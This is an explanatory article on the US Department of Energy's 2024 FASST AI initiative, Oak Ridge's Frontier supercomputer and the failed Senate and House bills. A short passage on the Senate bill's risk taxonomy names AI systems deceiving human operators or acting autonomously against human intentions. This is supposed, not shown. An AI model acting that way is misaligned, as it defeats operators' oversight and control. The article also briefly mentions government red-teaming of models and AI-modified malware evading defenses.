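# Oak Ridge, the Frontier supercomputer and the Department of Energy's FASST initiative

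## What was FASST, and why did DOE propose it?

Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST) was a 2024 proposal by the US Department of Energy (DOE) to build very capable AI models for scientific research, energy and national security. DOE planned to train them on data from its laboratories, using its own supercomputers and staff. FASST never became a funded program. Congress did not pass the bills that would have authorized it, and the Trump administration later replaced it with the Genesis Mission.

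### The department, the laboratory and the machine

DOE grew out of the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build an atomic bomb, and owns 17 national laboratories. Its Office of Science is the largest US supporter of basic research in the physical sciences. Another part of DOE, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL), in Tennessee, is one of DOE's 17 national laboratories. It dates from the early 1940s, when its staff built the first nuclear reactor to run continuously, and it now does both open science and national security work. Its Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) runs supercomputers and gives outside researchers time on them. The largest is Frontier, which in 2022 became the first machine to pass exascale, or a billion billion (10^18) arithmetic operations a second.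 DOE has since added two more exascale machines, Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory and El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

The word "frontier" has several meanings here. "Frontier" with a capital letter is the Oak Ridge supercomputer, while "frontier AI" means the most capable AI models of the day, whoever builds them. DOE used "frontier-scale" for computing on the scale those models need. The "Frontiers" in FASST's name are frontiers of research, and the initiative was never a plan for the Oak Ridge machine alone. Its supporters did not all use the same name. The Energy Sciences Coalition, a group of universities, scientific societies and companies that lobbies for DOE research, wrote "Foundations" instead of "Frontiers" in its June 2024 statement, *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Initiative for Science, Energy, and National Security*.

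### From workshops to a proposal

Laboratory scientists were asking for something like FASST well before it was named. Their first round of workshops, in 2019, led to Argonne National Laboratory's *AI for Science*, a report on where DOE could apply machine learning. At the time, it seemed reasonable to let each research group adopt AI at its own pace.

A second round in 2022 changed the advice. Carter, Feddema and colleagues (2023) reported the results for six laboratories in *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security*, with Doug Kothe of ORNL on the program committee. Very large language models had by then shown abilities that smaller ones lacked, and the committee argued that piecemeal adoption would leave DOE following others. The committee was most interested in surrogate models and foundation models. A surrogate model learns from the output of a physics simulation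 to predict the simulation's results much faster. The report's example from fusion research ran more than 5,000 times faster than the original code. A foundation model learns from broad data, and scientists then adapt it to many tasks.

Carter and colleagues asked for a set of campaigns, each on the scale of the Exascale Computing Project, in which more than 1,000 people had prepared DOE for machines like Frontier. In each campaign, hundreds of people would gather data from across the laboratories, add simulation results, train and test large models, and build the shared software. Their request included most of what DOE later proposed under FASST.

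President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI gave DOE a political opening for FASST. It required DOE to set up an office to coordinate its work on AI and other emerging technologies. The Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies opened that December, with Helena Fu as director. Deputy Secretary David Turk announced FASST on 7 May 2024 at an AI exposition in Washington. Axios reported in *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* that Turk pitched a model like ChatGPT, except that "it speaks physics and chemistry".

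The roadmap followed on 16 July. *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2024) stated the aim of building the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems for US researchers, including the 40,000 scientists at the laboratories. In September, DOE published a request for information in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invited companies, universities and civil society groups to comment by 11 November. The request still described FASST as a "proposed" initiative.

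### The four pillars

DOE divided FASST into four pillars: AI-ready data, computing platforms, models, and applications. The models would depend on the data and computing platforms, the applications would depend on the models, and some applications would produce new data.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2024), a set of slides for an advisory committee, describes the data pillar as a plan to turn DOE's classified and unclassified holdings into the world's largest high-quality store of AI-ready datasets. AI-ready data has been cleaned, organized and, where necessary, labeled so that a model can learn from it. DOE's accelerators, X-ray light sources, neutron sources and genomics facilities produce a great deal of raw data, but preparing it is slow because facilities manage their data differently and lack common standards for sharing it.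 Fu gave senators a modest example of this work at a hearing on 12 September 2024, the record of which was printed as the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research* (2025). DOE had digitized the government's environmental review documents, which normally sit in binders on a shelf, and made them available to anyone who wanted to build tools for faster permitting.

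The computing pillar covered new supercomputers that would use less energy for AI work, along with algorithms, storage, fast networks and development agreements with vendors. DOE had a practical reason to want more machines. Rick Stevens, head of computing at Argonne and one of FASST's architects, presented a sketch of the plan to a DOE advisory committee in late May 2024. FYI's *'AI for Science' Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024) reports that Stevens expected that building the models could "completely consume" both of the Office of Science's exascale computers, Frontier and Aurora, and that DOE would then also need capacity for about 200,000 researchers to use the models each day. A year earlier, Carter and colleagues had sounded less concerned, estimating that the same two machines would have nearly five times the capacity of the system on which OpenAI trained GPT-4. The two statements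 are compatible, because a machine can be large enough to train a model and still have no time left for other users during the training.

DOE would have used the data and machines to train and test its own models. Stevens gave 11 examples, ranging from particle physics to the electric grid, and suggested that a further model might combine their output for interdisciplinary research. Each would take around 100 people to develop and evaluate, and Stevens estimated a total need of about 2,000 additional staff. This pillar also had a safety purpose. By building large models itself, DOE expected to learn how their behavior changes with scale, and so to predict and manage unplanned abilities.

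FASST's planned applications included batteries made from abundant materials, new cancer drugs, better control of the grid and modernization of the nuclear stockpile. DOE also planned automated laboratories, in which a model would propose a material, robots would make it and measure its properties, and the measurements would go back into the data store to train the next model. If this worked, DOE would have had a growing supply of experimental data that nobody could collect from the web.

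DOE pointed to early results as proof that the approach was sound. Scientific Computing World listed two. A cancer drug from Lawrence Livermore and the company BridgeBio had reached clinical trials, and a battery material from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Microsoft uses 70% less lithium. Both projects predate FASST and had a company as partner, so they are good evidence that DOE's laboratories can use AI but weaker evidence that they needed a new federal initiative to do it.

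### DOE's case for a public program

DOE warned in a fact sheet that the government's AI capabilities lagged industry's in some strategic areas while foreign adversaries were investing at scale (quoted in Dabbs, 2024, *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research*). Fu (2024), in *Testimony of Helena Fu*, concluded that the government needed its own tools and experts because it could not rely on outsiders to guarantee the nuclear deterrent, the energy supply or the country's scientific lead.

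The economic argument was that companies would not do this work unprompted. Fu told Axios that FASST would take on problems in which the private sector would not or could not invest. Stevens said that the laboratories had asked AI companies about training on DOE's enormous scientific datasets, and that the companies were interested but could not afford to. His laboratory stood to gain from FASST, but the argument also had some support from industry. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body with nearly 400 member companies, told DOE that the market had historically neglected foundation models for science (SIIA, 2024). The argument is strongest for classified work, because companies cannot train models on weapons data without access to it.

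DOE also presented FASST as a way to help govern AI. Fu wrote that the laboratories could supply computing resources to the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that developed tests for AI systems, and give the government an independent way to detect sudden jumps in what models can do. NNSA had already been evaluating both open and proprietary models before the executive order required it.

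At the Senate hearing, Fu also argued for FASST on grounds of trust. Senator Angus King of Maine had just read out a ChatGPT poem about the committee that included a senator from Texas, though the committee had none. Fu replied that commercial language models learn from human writing across the internet, whereas FASST models would learn from scientific data that obeys the laws of physics, biology or mathematics and whose origin DOE could vouch for. She considered this essential for the electric grid, where a mistake can cause a blackout.

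Fu overstated a real contrast. Knowing where data comes from removes one source of error, but a model can still fail on conditions unlike those in its data, which is why Carter and colleagues wanted extensive test suites for every model. The laboratories also planned to use human writing. Carter and colleagues described, among other uses, a language model that would learn from published papers, technical reports and lab notebooks, and Stevens (2024), in *Frontier AI for Science, Security and Technology*, promised models that could extract information from millions of papers. Papers are better sources than most of the internet, but they still contain mistakes.

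### Objections in 2024

The most detailed public criticism came from Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who had left a DOE laboratory for the AI infrastructure industry. *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or*... (Lockwood, 2024) was his personal response to the request for information. He mainly complained that DOE had not decided what it meant by a foundation model. He wrote that DOE's speakers would talk about models with a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but their examples of success were scientific models with a few billion, which a supercomputer can train in a couple of hours. Lockwood thought that building one had little in common with building the other.

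Lockwood argued that industry was already building trillion-parameter models on a scale DOE could not match, and that a bigger general language model tends to beat a smaller one with extra training in a specialty. DOE's data did give it a real advantage in building small models for particular sciences, and it could use companies' large models to generate some of the training material. The argument against building large models applies less to those that learn from simulations or instrument readings, because Lockwood's evidence concerns language models. It is a strong argument against a government-built rival to ChatGPT, which Turk's pitch had brought to mind.

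Lockwood also doubted that DOE could still steer the market. Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, had disclosed that four customers accounted for almost half of its quarterly revenue, and DOE's computing programs could not afford orders of that size. DOE was also slower. OLCF took four years to go from hundreds of petaflops (a petaflop is a thousandth of an exaflop) to an exascale machine, a step that Lockwood said took Microsoft less than two. Lockwood argued that DOE should accept more risk, review less, and start by assuming that the industry's way of working was right.

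SIIA supported FASST and the Senate bill behind it, but it too told DOE that the plan could not be carried out at the proposed scale without commercial cloud computing. Both respondents had ties to businesses that might benefit from this advice. Stevens, who worked in the laboratories, had said much the same, at least about capacity.

Senator Joe Manchin, who chaired the Senate committee and had co-sponsored the bill, also asked whether Congress was paying the National Science Foundation (NSF) to recreate computing expertise that DOE already had. Fu and Shaun Gleason of ORNL answered that the NSF trains people and gives researchers broad access to computing, while DOE tackles problems that need large teams and machines. Divyansh Kaushik, a technology policy specialist who otherwise thought highly of FASST, told Axios that a model trained on classified data would give an adversary a single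 target from which to extract that data.

Funding was the most obvious difficulty. Stevens acknowledged that DOE had only its existing appropriations to carry out the executive order. DOE had asked for $455 million for AI projects of all kinds in fiscal year 2025, which FYI calculated was 53% more than it spent in 2023. The Energy Sciences Coalition wanted at least $1 billion a year for FASST, the Senate bill would have allowed $2.4 billion, and Kaushik thought the work would arguably take tens of billions over five years. The figures probably varied so widely because nobody had settled how large the models would be.

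DOE therefore depended on Congress in an election year, and its comment period closed six days after Donald Trump won the presidency. In separate notes from that month, Lockwood could not give a schedule for FASST because it had no funding.

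## What was Oak Ridge's role, and could Frontier train the models FASST wanted?

The U.S. Department of Energy never gave Oak Ridge a defined job in FASST. When it announced its roadmap in July 2024, it presented the initiative as the work of all 17 laboratories and assigned no task to Oak Ridge or Frontier. The best guide to the laboratory's likely role is what its managers told Congress that year and what its staff were already doing.

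Georgia Tourassi, who ran computing at ORNL, described FASST to a House committee in February 2024, three months before DOE announced it. *Testimony of Dr. Georgia Tourassi* (Tourassi, 2024) describes AI research centers that several laboratories would run together, using exascale-class computers. Shaun Gleason, ORNL's liaison between open science and national security work, testified to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources that September. In *Testimony of Dr. Shaun Gleason*, Gleason (2024) did not mention FASST and declined to comment on legislation, but said that Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan could train and test the largest foundation models. According to the hearing record, Gleason added in person that ORNL had recently worked with Microsoft and the chipmaker Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) on software that could train a trillion-parameter model on Frontier. The size mattered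 because the Senate bill behind FASST counted any model with more than a trillion parameters as frontier AI.

Oak Ridge also had specialists who, Gleason told the senators, work alongside outside researchers, some helping with the supercomputer and some with the science. The laboratory also produced useful data, including at its Spallation Neutron Source, where scientists use neutrons to study materials. In *ORNL's AI Initiative*, Balaprakash presented a model that analyzes neutron data on Frontier during an experiment and determines when to stop it, which could shorten experiments on one instrument by about 30%. For the security side of FASST, ORNL had a Center for AI Security Research. Gleason wrote that ORNL had used AI to modify malicious software so that it got past the latest commercial AI-based defenses about 80% of the time, and had shared the result with the vendors.

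DOE worked with IBM and Nvidia to keep Oak Ridge's older supercomputer, Summit, running for an extra year to support the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). NAIRR, which is separate from FASST, is led by the National Science Foundation and aims to give US researchers computing power, data and models for AI work. Summit was then the seventh-fastest supercomputer in the world and had approval to handle sensitive data, so it suited research on personal and proprietary records. Tourassi expected FASST to need exascale machines. At Oak Ridge that meant Frontier, which already had plenty of users.

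### Frontier and its users

Frontier consists of thousands of computers, or nodes, on a fast network. It had 9,408 nodes in 2024, according to Holmen (2024), and the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Frontier User Guide* now lists 9,856. Each node has one ordinary processor and four AMD MI250X cards, which do most of the arithmetic. Each card contains two graphics processing units (GPUs), so a node has eight, each with 64 gigabytes (GB) of fast memory. The 2024 machine therefore had 75,264 GPUs, but some writers count cards instead, so published totals for Frontier can differ by a factor of two.

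On Frontier, data moves more slowly between GPUs that are farther apart. Two GPUs on the same card can exchange 200 GB a second, while GPUs on different cards in the same node can exchange 50 to 100 GB a second. The eight GPUs in a node share a connection of 100 GB a second to the rest of the machine, or 12.5 GB a second each. Anyone who splits an AI model across Frontier therefore tries to keep the heaviest traffic inside a node.

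Many projects share Frontier. Up to 60% of its time goes to INCITE, a DOE program that is open to researchers worldwide and selects projects by peer review. INCITE expects its 2027 awards to be between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours each (a node-hour is one node used for one hour), and applicants who want more must make a specific case for it. insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025) reports that a second DOE program gets 10% to 30%.

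Demand for computing time is high. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (2026) reported that for 2026, INCITE received 143 proposals requesting more than 141 million node-hours on its machines at Oak Ridge and Argonne, and gave time to 75 projects. One of the larger awards on Frontier, about 1.2 million node-hours, went to a study of a protein on the surface of HIV. Another 1.1 million went to research for a pilot fusion plant.

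### How to fit a trillion parameters on the machine

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, measuring its error, and adjusting its parameters to reduce that error. During training, GPUs must store several numbers for every parameter. Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*, counted 14 bytes per parameter. Six bytes hold two copies of the parameter at different levels of precision, four hold its gradient (which indicates how to adjust it), and four hold a running average of past gradients. For a trillion parameters, the sum is:

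10^12 parameters × 14 bytes = 14 terabytes

14,000 GB ÷ 64 GB per GPU ≈ 219 GPUs

This is a minimum, because it leaves out the intermediate results of each calculation. Lockwood (2024), in *A closer look at "training" a trillion-parameter model on Frontier*, noted that other researchers count 16 bytes per parameter, since the usual training method keeps a second running average. Dash and colleagues gave 24 terabytes in their introduction, and Lockwood could not explain the difference. At 24 terabytes, a single copy of the model would need 375 GPUs.

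The Oak Ridge team used 512 GPUs for each copy of the model and divided the work in two ways. One of these, tensor parallelism, splits the calculations within a layer. The eight GPUs in a node each hold a slice of the layer's parameters, compute a partial result, and combine their results before moving on. They have to do this in every layer, so Dash and colleagues advised against spreading a layer over more than one node.

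Pipeline parallelism splits the model between layers. The trillion-parameter model had 128 layers, and the team placed two on each of 64 nodes. The first node processes a small piece of the training batch, passes the result to the second node, and starts on the next piece. Once a piece reaches the last node, the calculation runs back through the line to produce the gradients. Some nodes are idle while the line fills and empties. With p nodes and m pieces, the idle time is roughly (p − 1)/m of the working time, or about 4% for 64 nodes and 1,600 pieces.

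To speed up training, the team added more copies of the model, a method known as data parallelism. Each copy uses 512 GPUs and processes different text. The copies average their gradients so that they all make the same adjustment. To save memory, the team also divided the running averages among the copies instead of storing a full set in each.

### What the Oak Ridge team tested

The team used Megatron-DeepSpeed, training software from Nvidia and Microsoft that was written for Nvidia chips. Dash and colleagues converted it to run on Frontier, and AMD developers helped supply versions of some essential software packages. The team then ran an automated search for good settings on a 175-billion-parameter model. Each trial used up to 16 nodes for at most 20 minutes, and many ran out of memory. The results guided the settings for the trillion-parameter model.

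Dash and colleagues reported the following speeds, in teraflops (trillions of operations a second). A GPU's theoretical peak for this kind of arithmetic is 191.5 teraflops.

| Parameters | Speed per GPU | Share of peak | Most GPUs in scaling tests | Weak scaling | Strong scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 billion | 73.5 teraflops | 38.4% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| 175 billion | 69.2 teraflops | 36.1% | 1,024 | 100% | 89.9% |
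| 1 trillion | 61.2 teraflops | 32.0% | 3,072 | 100% | 87.1% |

The scaling columns show how much of its speed each GPU kept as the team added more GPUs. In the weak scaling tests, the team increased the training batch size in proportion to the number of GPUs. In the strong scaling tests, it kept the batch size fixed, which is harder because each GPU has less to do between exchanges of data. The largest test used 384 nodes, or about 4% of Frontier.

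These experiments are probably what Gleason had in mind at the Senate hearing. The model size and the machine match, AMD developers took part, and Microsoft had helped to write the original software. But every author was from ORNL or Université Paris-Saclay, so if Gleason meant this work, "partnered" overstated Microsoft's part in it. Balaprakash (2024), of ORNL, told other supercomputing specialists that the software had taken "no heroic effort" and had depended largely on existing code. This was good news for anyone with AMD chips, but it meant the software alone gave Oak Ridge no special claim to a place in FASST.

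The team ran a trillion-parameter model for ten iterations, or rounds of adjustment, to measure the speed, and did not try to train it to completion. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Going big* reports that training ran for a few hours on about 100 million tokens, which it calls a ten-thousandth of the data needed. That is one part in 200,000 of the 20 trillion tokens in Dash and colleagues' main example. Feiyi Wang, one of the researchers, said they "didn't get anywhere near the finish line". Lockwood wrote the blog post partly out of annoyance at headlines that claimed they had.

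ORNL's managers were sometimes careless with the numbers. Tourassi told the House committee that the models ran on 1,024 and 3,072 nodes, but those were the numbers of GPUs. Balaprakash's slides list "more than 80% efficiency", which fits the scaling results, but Wang said that about 70% of the computing power had gone unused. Gleason was more careful, saying that the software "can train" such a model. But a test of a few hours cannot show whether training would remain stable for months, or how much time the operators would lose to hardware failures.

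### How long a full training run would take

A rough training time, which Dash and colleagues did not publish, follows from their figures. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token. For a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

At 61.2 teraflops each, 3,072 GPUs perform about 1.9 × 10^17 operations a second and would need 20 years to finish the run. All 75,264 GPUs in the 2024 machine would perform about 4.6 × 10^18 and need ten months, if none slowed down as the job grew. Lockwood's estimate was much shorter, at most 146 days on the whole machine even for 30 trillion tokens, because it was based on every GPU running at its theoretical peak. Training on only one trillion tokens would take about 15 days, but Dash and colleagues cited research suggesting that a model of this size can keep learning from at least 20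 times as much data.

The ten-month estimate is optimistic because it assumes a very large batch, meaning the number of text samples processed for each adjustment to the model. Frontier could hold 147 copies of the model, and each copy processed 1,600 samples per adjustment in the weak scaling tests, so the full batch would be about 235,000 samples. The largest batch Dash and colleagues knew of for an open-source language model was about 8,000, and they warned that training can fail when batches are too large. Dividing 8,000 samples among 147 copies would give each about 54, too few to fill a line of 64 nodes. By the formula for idle time, the nodes would be idle for more than half of the run, and training would take about 20 months.

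Researchers could probably have improved on this. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025) describes a way to divide a model that makes more use of the fast links inside each node. It raised the speed per GPU by up to 70.7% over another method that its developers had already adapted for Frontier. But they tested it only on models with 10 and 20 billion parameters and on up to 384 GPUs, and they did not start from the same arrangement as Dash and colleagues. The gain may not carry over to a trillion parameters.

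Displacing other users would have been a bigger problem than the wait. Even with perfect scaling, the run would take about 68 million node-hours, or 34 times the top of INCITE's usual range. INCITE's entire share of Frontier is at most 52 million node-hours a year, before any allowance for maintenance. DOE could have trained one such model by turning away most of Frontier's users for most of a year. Stevens's warning that FASST's models could take up all of Frontier and Aurora therefore looks reasonable, even though the models need not all have been this large.

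### ORBIT, and how Frontier compares with company clusters

Most AI models trained on Frontier are far smaller. Tourassi said they have millions and often billions of parameters, and gave examples from climate research, fusion and cancer records. The climate work led to ORBIT, the Oak Ridge Base Foundation Model for Earth System Predictability. An ORNL team trained it on the output of CMIP6, an international collection of climate simulations, so scientists could adapt it to different forecasting tasks. Balaprakash reported that it predicts important atmospheric variables up to 30 days ahead with "competitive or better accuracy". That is the laboratory's own assessment, but ORBIT was also a finalist for the 2024 Gordon Bell Prize for Climate Modelling, a supercomputing award.

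ORBIT also gives a better idea of how AI training scales across most of Frontier. On 6,144 nodes it reached 1.6 exaflops with a scaling efficiency of 70%. At that efficiency, training the trillion-parameter model would have taken 14 months instead of ten, even with no limit on the batch size. ORBIT is a different kind of model, so the comparison is approximate.

ORBIT is close to what DOE said it wanted from FASST, and ORNL built it without FASST. The team still had to compete for computing time afterwards. *AI Initiative projects receive NAIRR, INCITE awards for foundation models*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reports that ORBIT's developers won time from INCITE to produce more detailed forecasts and from the NAIRR pilot to improve the model's accuracy. Other ORNL teams received time for models of turbulence, satellite observations and 3D imaging. A funded FASST could have given such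 projects a more dependable supply of computing time.

Frontier's supercomputer ranking is a poor guide to how it compares with AI companies' clusters, because the ranking uses the high-precision arithmetic that simulations need, while language models train at lower precision. TOP500's *Frontier* entry listed it second in the world in November 2025, at 1.35 exaflops and 24.6 megawatts. Carter and colleagues' comparison with GPT-4's training system is more relevant, but it dates from 2023. AI companies have kept building larger clusters since then, whereas Frontier has gained only about 5% more nodes since 2024. To train the trillion-parameter model in three months, a company would need a cluster more than three times as fast as all of Frontier would be with perfect scaling, and would have to reserve all of it for that one job.

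## What would the bills in Congress have done, and why did they fail?

DOE needed new money to build FASST at the scale it wanted, and Congress usually provides money in two steps. An authorization permits a program and may cap its spending, and an appropriation then supplies the money. In 2024, members of Congress introduced an authorization bill for DOE's AI work in each chamber. Committees approved both bills, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate, and both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

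### The Senate bill as introduced

Senators Joe Manchin, an independent from West Virginia, and Lisa Murkowski, a Republican from Alaska, introduced the *Department of Energy AI Act* (S. 4664) on 10 July 2024, six days before DOE published its roadmap. The bill would have given DOE 180 days to set up a central AI program called FASST and three years to develop "best-in-class" foundation models for open science and national security. The program's four components were DOE's four pillars in slightly different words.

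The bill would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in all. At least 10% had to go to education and training, and DOE had to set up at least eight AI research centers and give each at least $30 million a year. If Congress had appropriated the full amount, each of these two requirements would have taken about $240 million a year, leaving DOE to divide roughly 80% of the money as it saw fit. DOE would also have had to hire and train at least 500 new researchers, a quarter of the additional staff in Stevens's estimate.

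The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021 already gave DOE a legal basis for AI research. The bill would have added a much larger program with deadlines, and a spending figure that DOE's supporters could take to the appropriations committees. It would also have written Helena Fu's office into law, making it harder for a later administration to close. Other sections covered AI tools for environmental permits, faster studies of requests to connect power plants to the grid, and a report on the electricity that data centers use.

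Oak Ridge would have had to compete for a center, because the bill named no host laboratories and required DOE to choose them by merit review. A winning laboratory would have received at least $150 million over five years, and possibly more over seven, to pursue a single research goal. Oak Ridge would have been a strong candidate, because the bill required the centers to use existing computing systems as far as practicable and Frontier was one of the largest. But $30 million a year would not have fixed Frontier's crowded schedule. To do that, Oak Ridge would have needed a share of the separate money for new computers, which the bill did not divide among laboratories.

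### What the bill required on AI safety

Manchin and Murkowski's bill would have required DOE to set up research on alignment across the department, together with work on the risks, reliability and trustworthiness of AI. It defined alignment as a field of safety research that aims to make AI systems "behave in line with human intentions". But it set aside no money for alignment and specified no test that a model had to pass before DOE could use or release it.

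Some of the other definitions would have caused trouble, including the one for "frontier AI". It covered the unexplored leading edge of research, including models more capable than any in existence, but also every model with more than a trillion parameters. Parameter counts are a poor measure of ability. A model just over that threshold would have qualified even if its developers had run it for only a few hours, as the Oak Ridge team did.

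At the Senate hearing in September, Fu discussed a different measure, the number of operations used in training, and called it imperfect too. President Biden's executive order on AI used a threshold of 10^26 operations to identify the most powerful models. The trillion-parameter training run considered earlier for Frontier, at 1.2 × 10^26 operations, would have been just above that threshold.

The definition of a foundation model was stranger, because it required a model to have at least tens of billions of parameters and to be either good at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or easy to modify to become good at them. A small model of battery materials would not have qualified. Read literally, the bill ordered DOE to build models with dangerous abilities. DOE could have avoided this because the bill also called for "other AI technologies", but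 the definition is better suited to a rule for identifying risky models than to an order to build useful ones.

The most detailed safety provision was a program to evaluate and reduce the risks of AI. DOE would have consulted the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Commerce and the intelligence agencies, and would have drawn up a taxonomy (an organized list) of risks relevant to its missions. The bill required the taxonomy to cover at least seven abilities of AI systems:

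- generating information at a given level of classification;
- helping to generate nuclear weapons information;
- helping to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, or threats to infrastructure and energy security;
- helping to create malware and other cyber threats;
- undermining public trust in AI or in national security;
- deceiving a human operator or a computer system, or otherwise acting against an operator's goals;
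- acting with little or no human intervention in ways that conflict with human intentions.

Deception and unwanted autonomous action are alignment problems, and they could arise without any malicious user. Because the bill listed them alongside weapons information, DOE would have had to study whether a model might itself become a danger, as well as whether someone might misuse it. The bill would not have let DOE require companies to submit their models for testing. *Department of Energy AI Act*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, classifies the bill as applying mainly to government.

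NNSA was already doing part of this work through "red-teaming", which means probing models for dangerous abilities. Fu told senators that data scientists worked with nuclear and radiological experts in these tests to compare the models' capabilities. Such experts matter because much of the information needed to check a model's answers about nuclear weapons is classified.

Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked Fu how DOE was working with other agencies on AI safety research, and worried that the country had "the cart before the horse". Fu replied that DOE was preparing an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute so that the institute could draw on DOE's expertise. Neither the tests nor the agreement depended on S. 4664, which would have given the work a firmer legal basis and extended it to deception and autonomy.

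### The September hearing

Manchin opened the hearing with a chart that gave China 37% of high-quality AI research papers and the United States 13%. The committee used papers because the US government did not trust China's spending figures. Manchin overstated what the chart proved about how far behind the United States was. Kaushik, the technology policy specialist, told the senators later in the hearing that papers mostly show who leads in basic research. Kaushik thought American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic still had the best models, although the Chinese developer DeepSeek was producing competitive ones.

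Manchin also put into the record a letter of support from AMD, Arm, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), Intel and Micron. All five companies sell or design computing hardware, which the bill would have had DOE buy in large amounts, and HPE and AMD had supplied Frontier. Their support shows that the industry wanted the program, but it is weak evidence that DOE needed it.

The senators' main worry about cost was duplication. After Manchin's questions about the NSF, King asked Fu to assure him that DOE was not repeating other agencies' work on quantum and advanced computing. Fu said it was not, and that a White House office coordinated the quantum work. Kaushik added that the NSF concentrates on basic research with no near-term use, while DOE's laboratories also serve national security. Manchin closed by saying that nobody wanted to be "robbing Peter to pay Paul". The bill directed DOE to minimize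 duplication among its own centers and within the department, but it did not require coordination with the NSF.

John Barrasso of Wyoming, the committee's senior Republican, was more concerned about China's access to the laboratories. He cited a 2022 report by Strider Technologies, a private intelligence company, on Chinese scientists who had worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory and then helped China develop military technology. He believed that most of the Chinese nationals still at the laboratories were acting in good faith, but warned that their government could coerce or bribe them. He also objected that DOE had received an outside study of its counterintelligence work in unclassified form and then classified it.

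Barrasso asked why DOE still worked with researchers from the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of Chinese universities with military ties. According to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, Fu replied that DOE as an agency had no ongoing bilateral cooperation with them. Fu added that the laboratories screened foreign nationals and banned participation in foreign governments' talent recruitment programs. Kaushik wanted taxpayer-funded researchers to cut all ties with the seven universities, but credited DOE with being ahead of other agencies on research security.

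Tighter access would make the program harder to staff. Kaushik testified that 59% of top-tier AI researchers work in the United States, and that only about 20% of those earned their undergraduate degrees there. Gleason could not recall losing staff to other countries but said that Oak Ridge lost many to industry. Fu noted that companies paid considerably more. The bill's 500 new researchers would therefore have been hard to find even without stricter screening.

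### The version that lost its money

Manchin and Murkowski rewrote their own bill in the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute*. The committee adopted the new version on 19 November 2024, and Manchin reported it to the full Senate two days later.

The new text, also titled the *Department of Energy AI Act* (U.S. Senate, 2024), kept the FASST program, the eight centers, the 500 researchers and the alignment research. It dropped the authorization of $2.4 billion a year, the $30 million minimum for each center and the 10% share for education and training. Appropriators could still have funded FASST, but its supporters would have had no authorized amount to cite. A laboratory that won a center would have had to run it with no promise of funding.

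The selection rules also changed. DOE would have had to try to give at least one center a focus on applied energy, and to consider geographic diversity, which might have helped Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, because several of its main computing rivals are in California and New Mexico. But the changes also made Frontier's size a less decisive advantage.

The sponsors added two risks to the taxonomy: vulnerability to attacks that compromise data, and vulnerability to any emerging or unforeseen risk that the Secretary of Energy might identify. They also added references to security and cybersecurity throughout the bill.

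The largest addition was a section on foreign visitors. According to its findings, about 40,000 foreign citizens had access to the laboratories' premises, information or technology in fiscal year 2023, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia. DOE's counterintelligence office would have written a policy for assessing visitors from countries that US intelligence considered a direct threat, and advised a laboratory when the office had reason to suspect someone. The laboratories could have rejected the advice, but DOE would have had to tell Congress every quarter how often they did. This section's authorization of "such sums as may be necessary" was the only one left in the bill.

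Many descriptions of S. 4664 omit these changes. AGORA's summary, for example, still states that the bill "allocates $2.4 billion annually", but even the introduced version would have authorized that amount, not allocated it.

The sponsors' reason for removing the money is not on record. FastDemocracy's *Department of Energy AI Act*, a bill-tracking page, notes that the committee sent the bill to the Senate without a written report, where it would normally explain its changes. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Opening Statement* (2024), which Manchin prepared for a meeting on 26 September, may offer a clue. Manchin praised the AI bill, then warned that bills with a cost to the government would go no further unless their sponsors found a way to pay for them. He did not name S. 4664 as one of those bills, and he may have had others in mind, since an authorization spends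 nothing by itself.

### The House bill

Representatives Brandon Williams, a New York Republican, and Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, introduced H.R. 9671, the *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, on 18 September 2024. It would have authorized $300 million a year for fiscal years 2025 to 2030, one-eighth of the Senate bill's original annual figure. It did not mention FASST, NNSA or alignment.

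Williams and Bonamici proposed a broader research program instead of a central effort to build very large models. Universities, companies and nonprofits could have competed with the national laboratories for research money. DOE would have supported at least two AI institutes and set up a test site for energy-efficient data center technology. It would also have upgraded its existing computers for AI, which could have benefited Oak Ridge directly.

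The House bill addressed duplication more explicitly than Manchin's, requiring DOE to coordinate its shared AI resources with the NSF. On safety, it called for research on how to explain, test and control AI systems, and for a taxonomy of risks. But it let DOE choose which risks to include, so a future DOE could legally have left out deception or autonomy.

| | Senate bill, July 2024 | Senate bill, November 2024 | House bill, September 2024 |
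|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized for AI program | $2.4 billion a year for 5 years | No sum | $300 million a year for 6 years |
| Centers or institutes | At least 8 | At least 8 | At least 2 |
| Minimum for each | $30 million a year | None | None |
| New researchers | At least 500 | At least 500 | No number |
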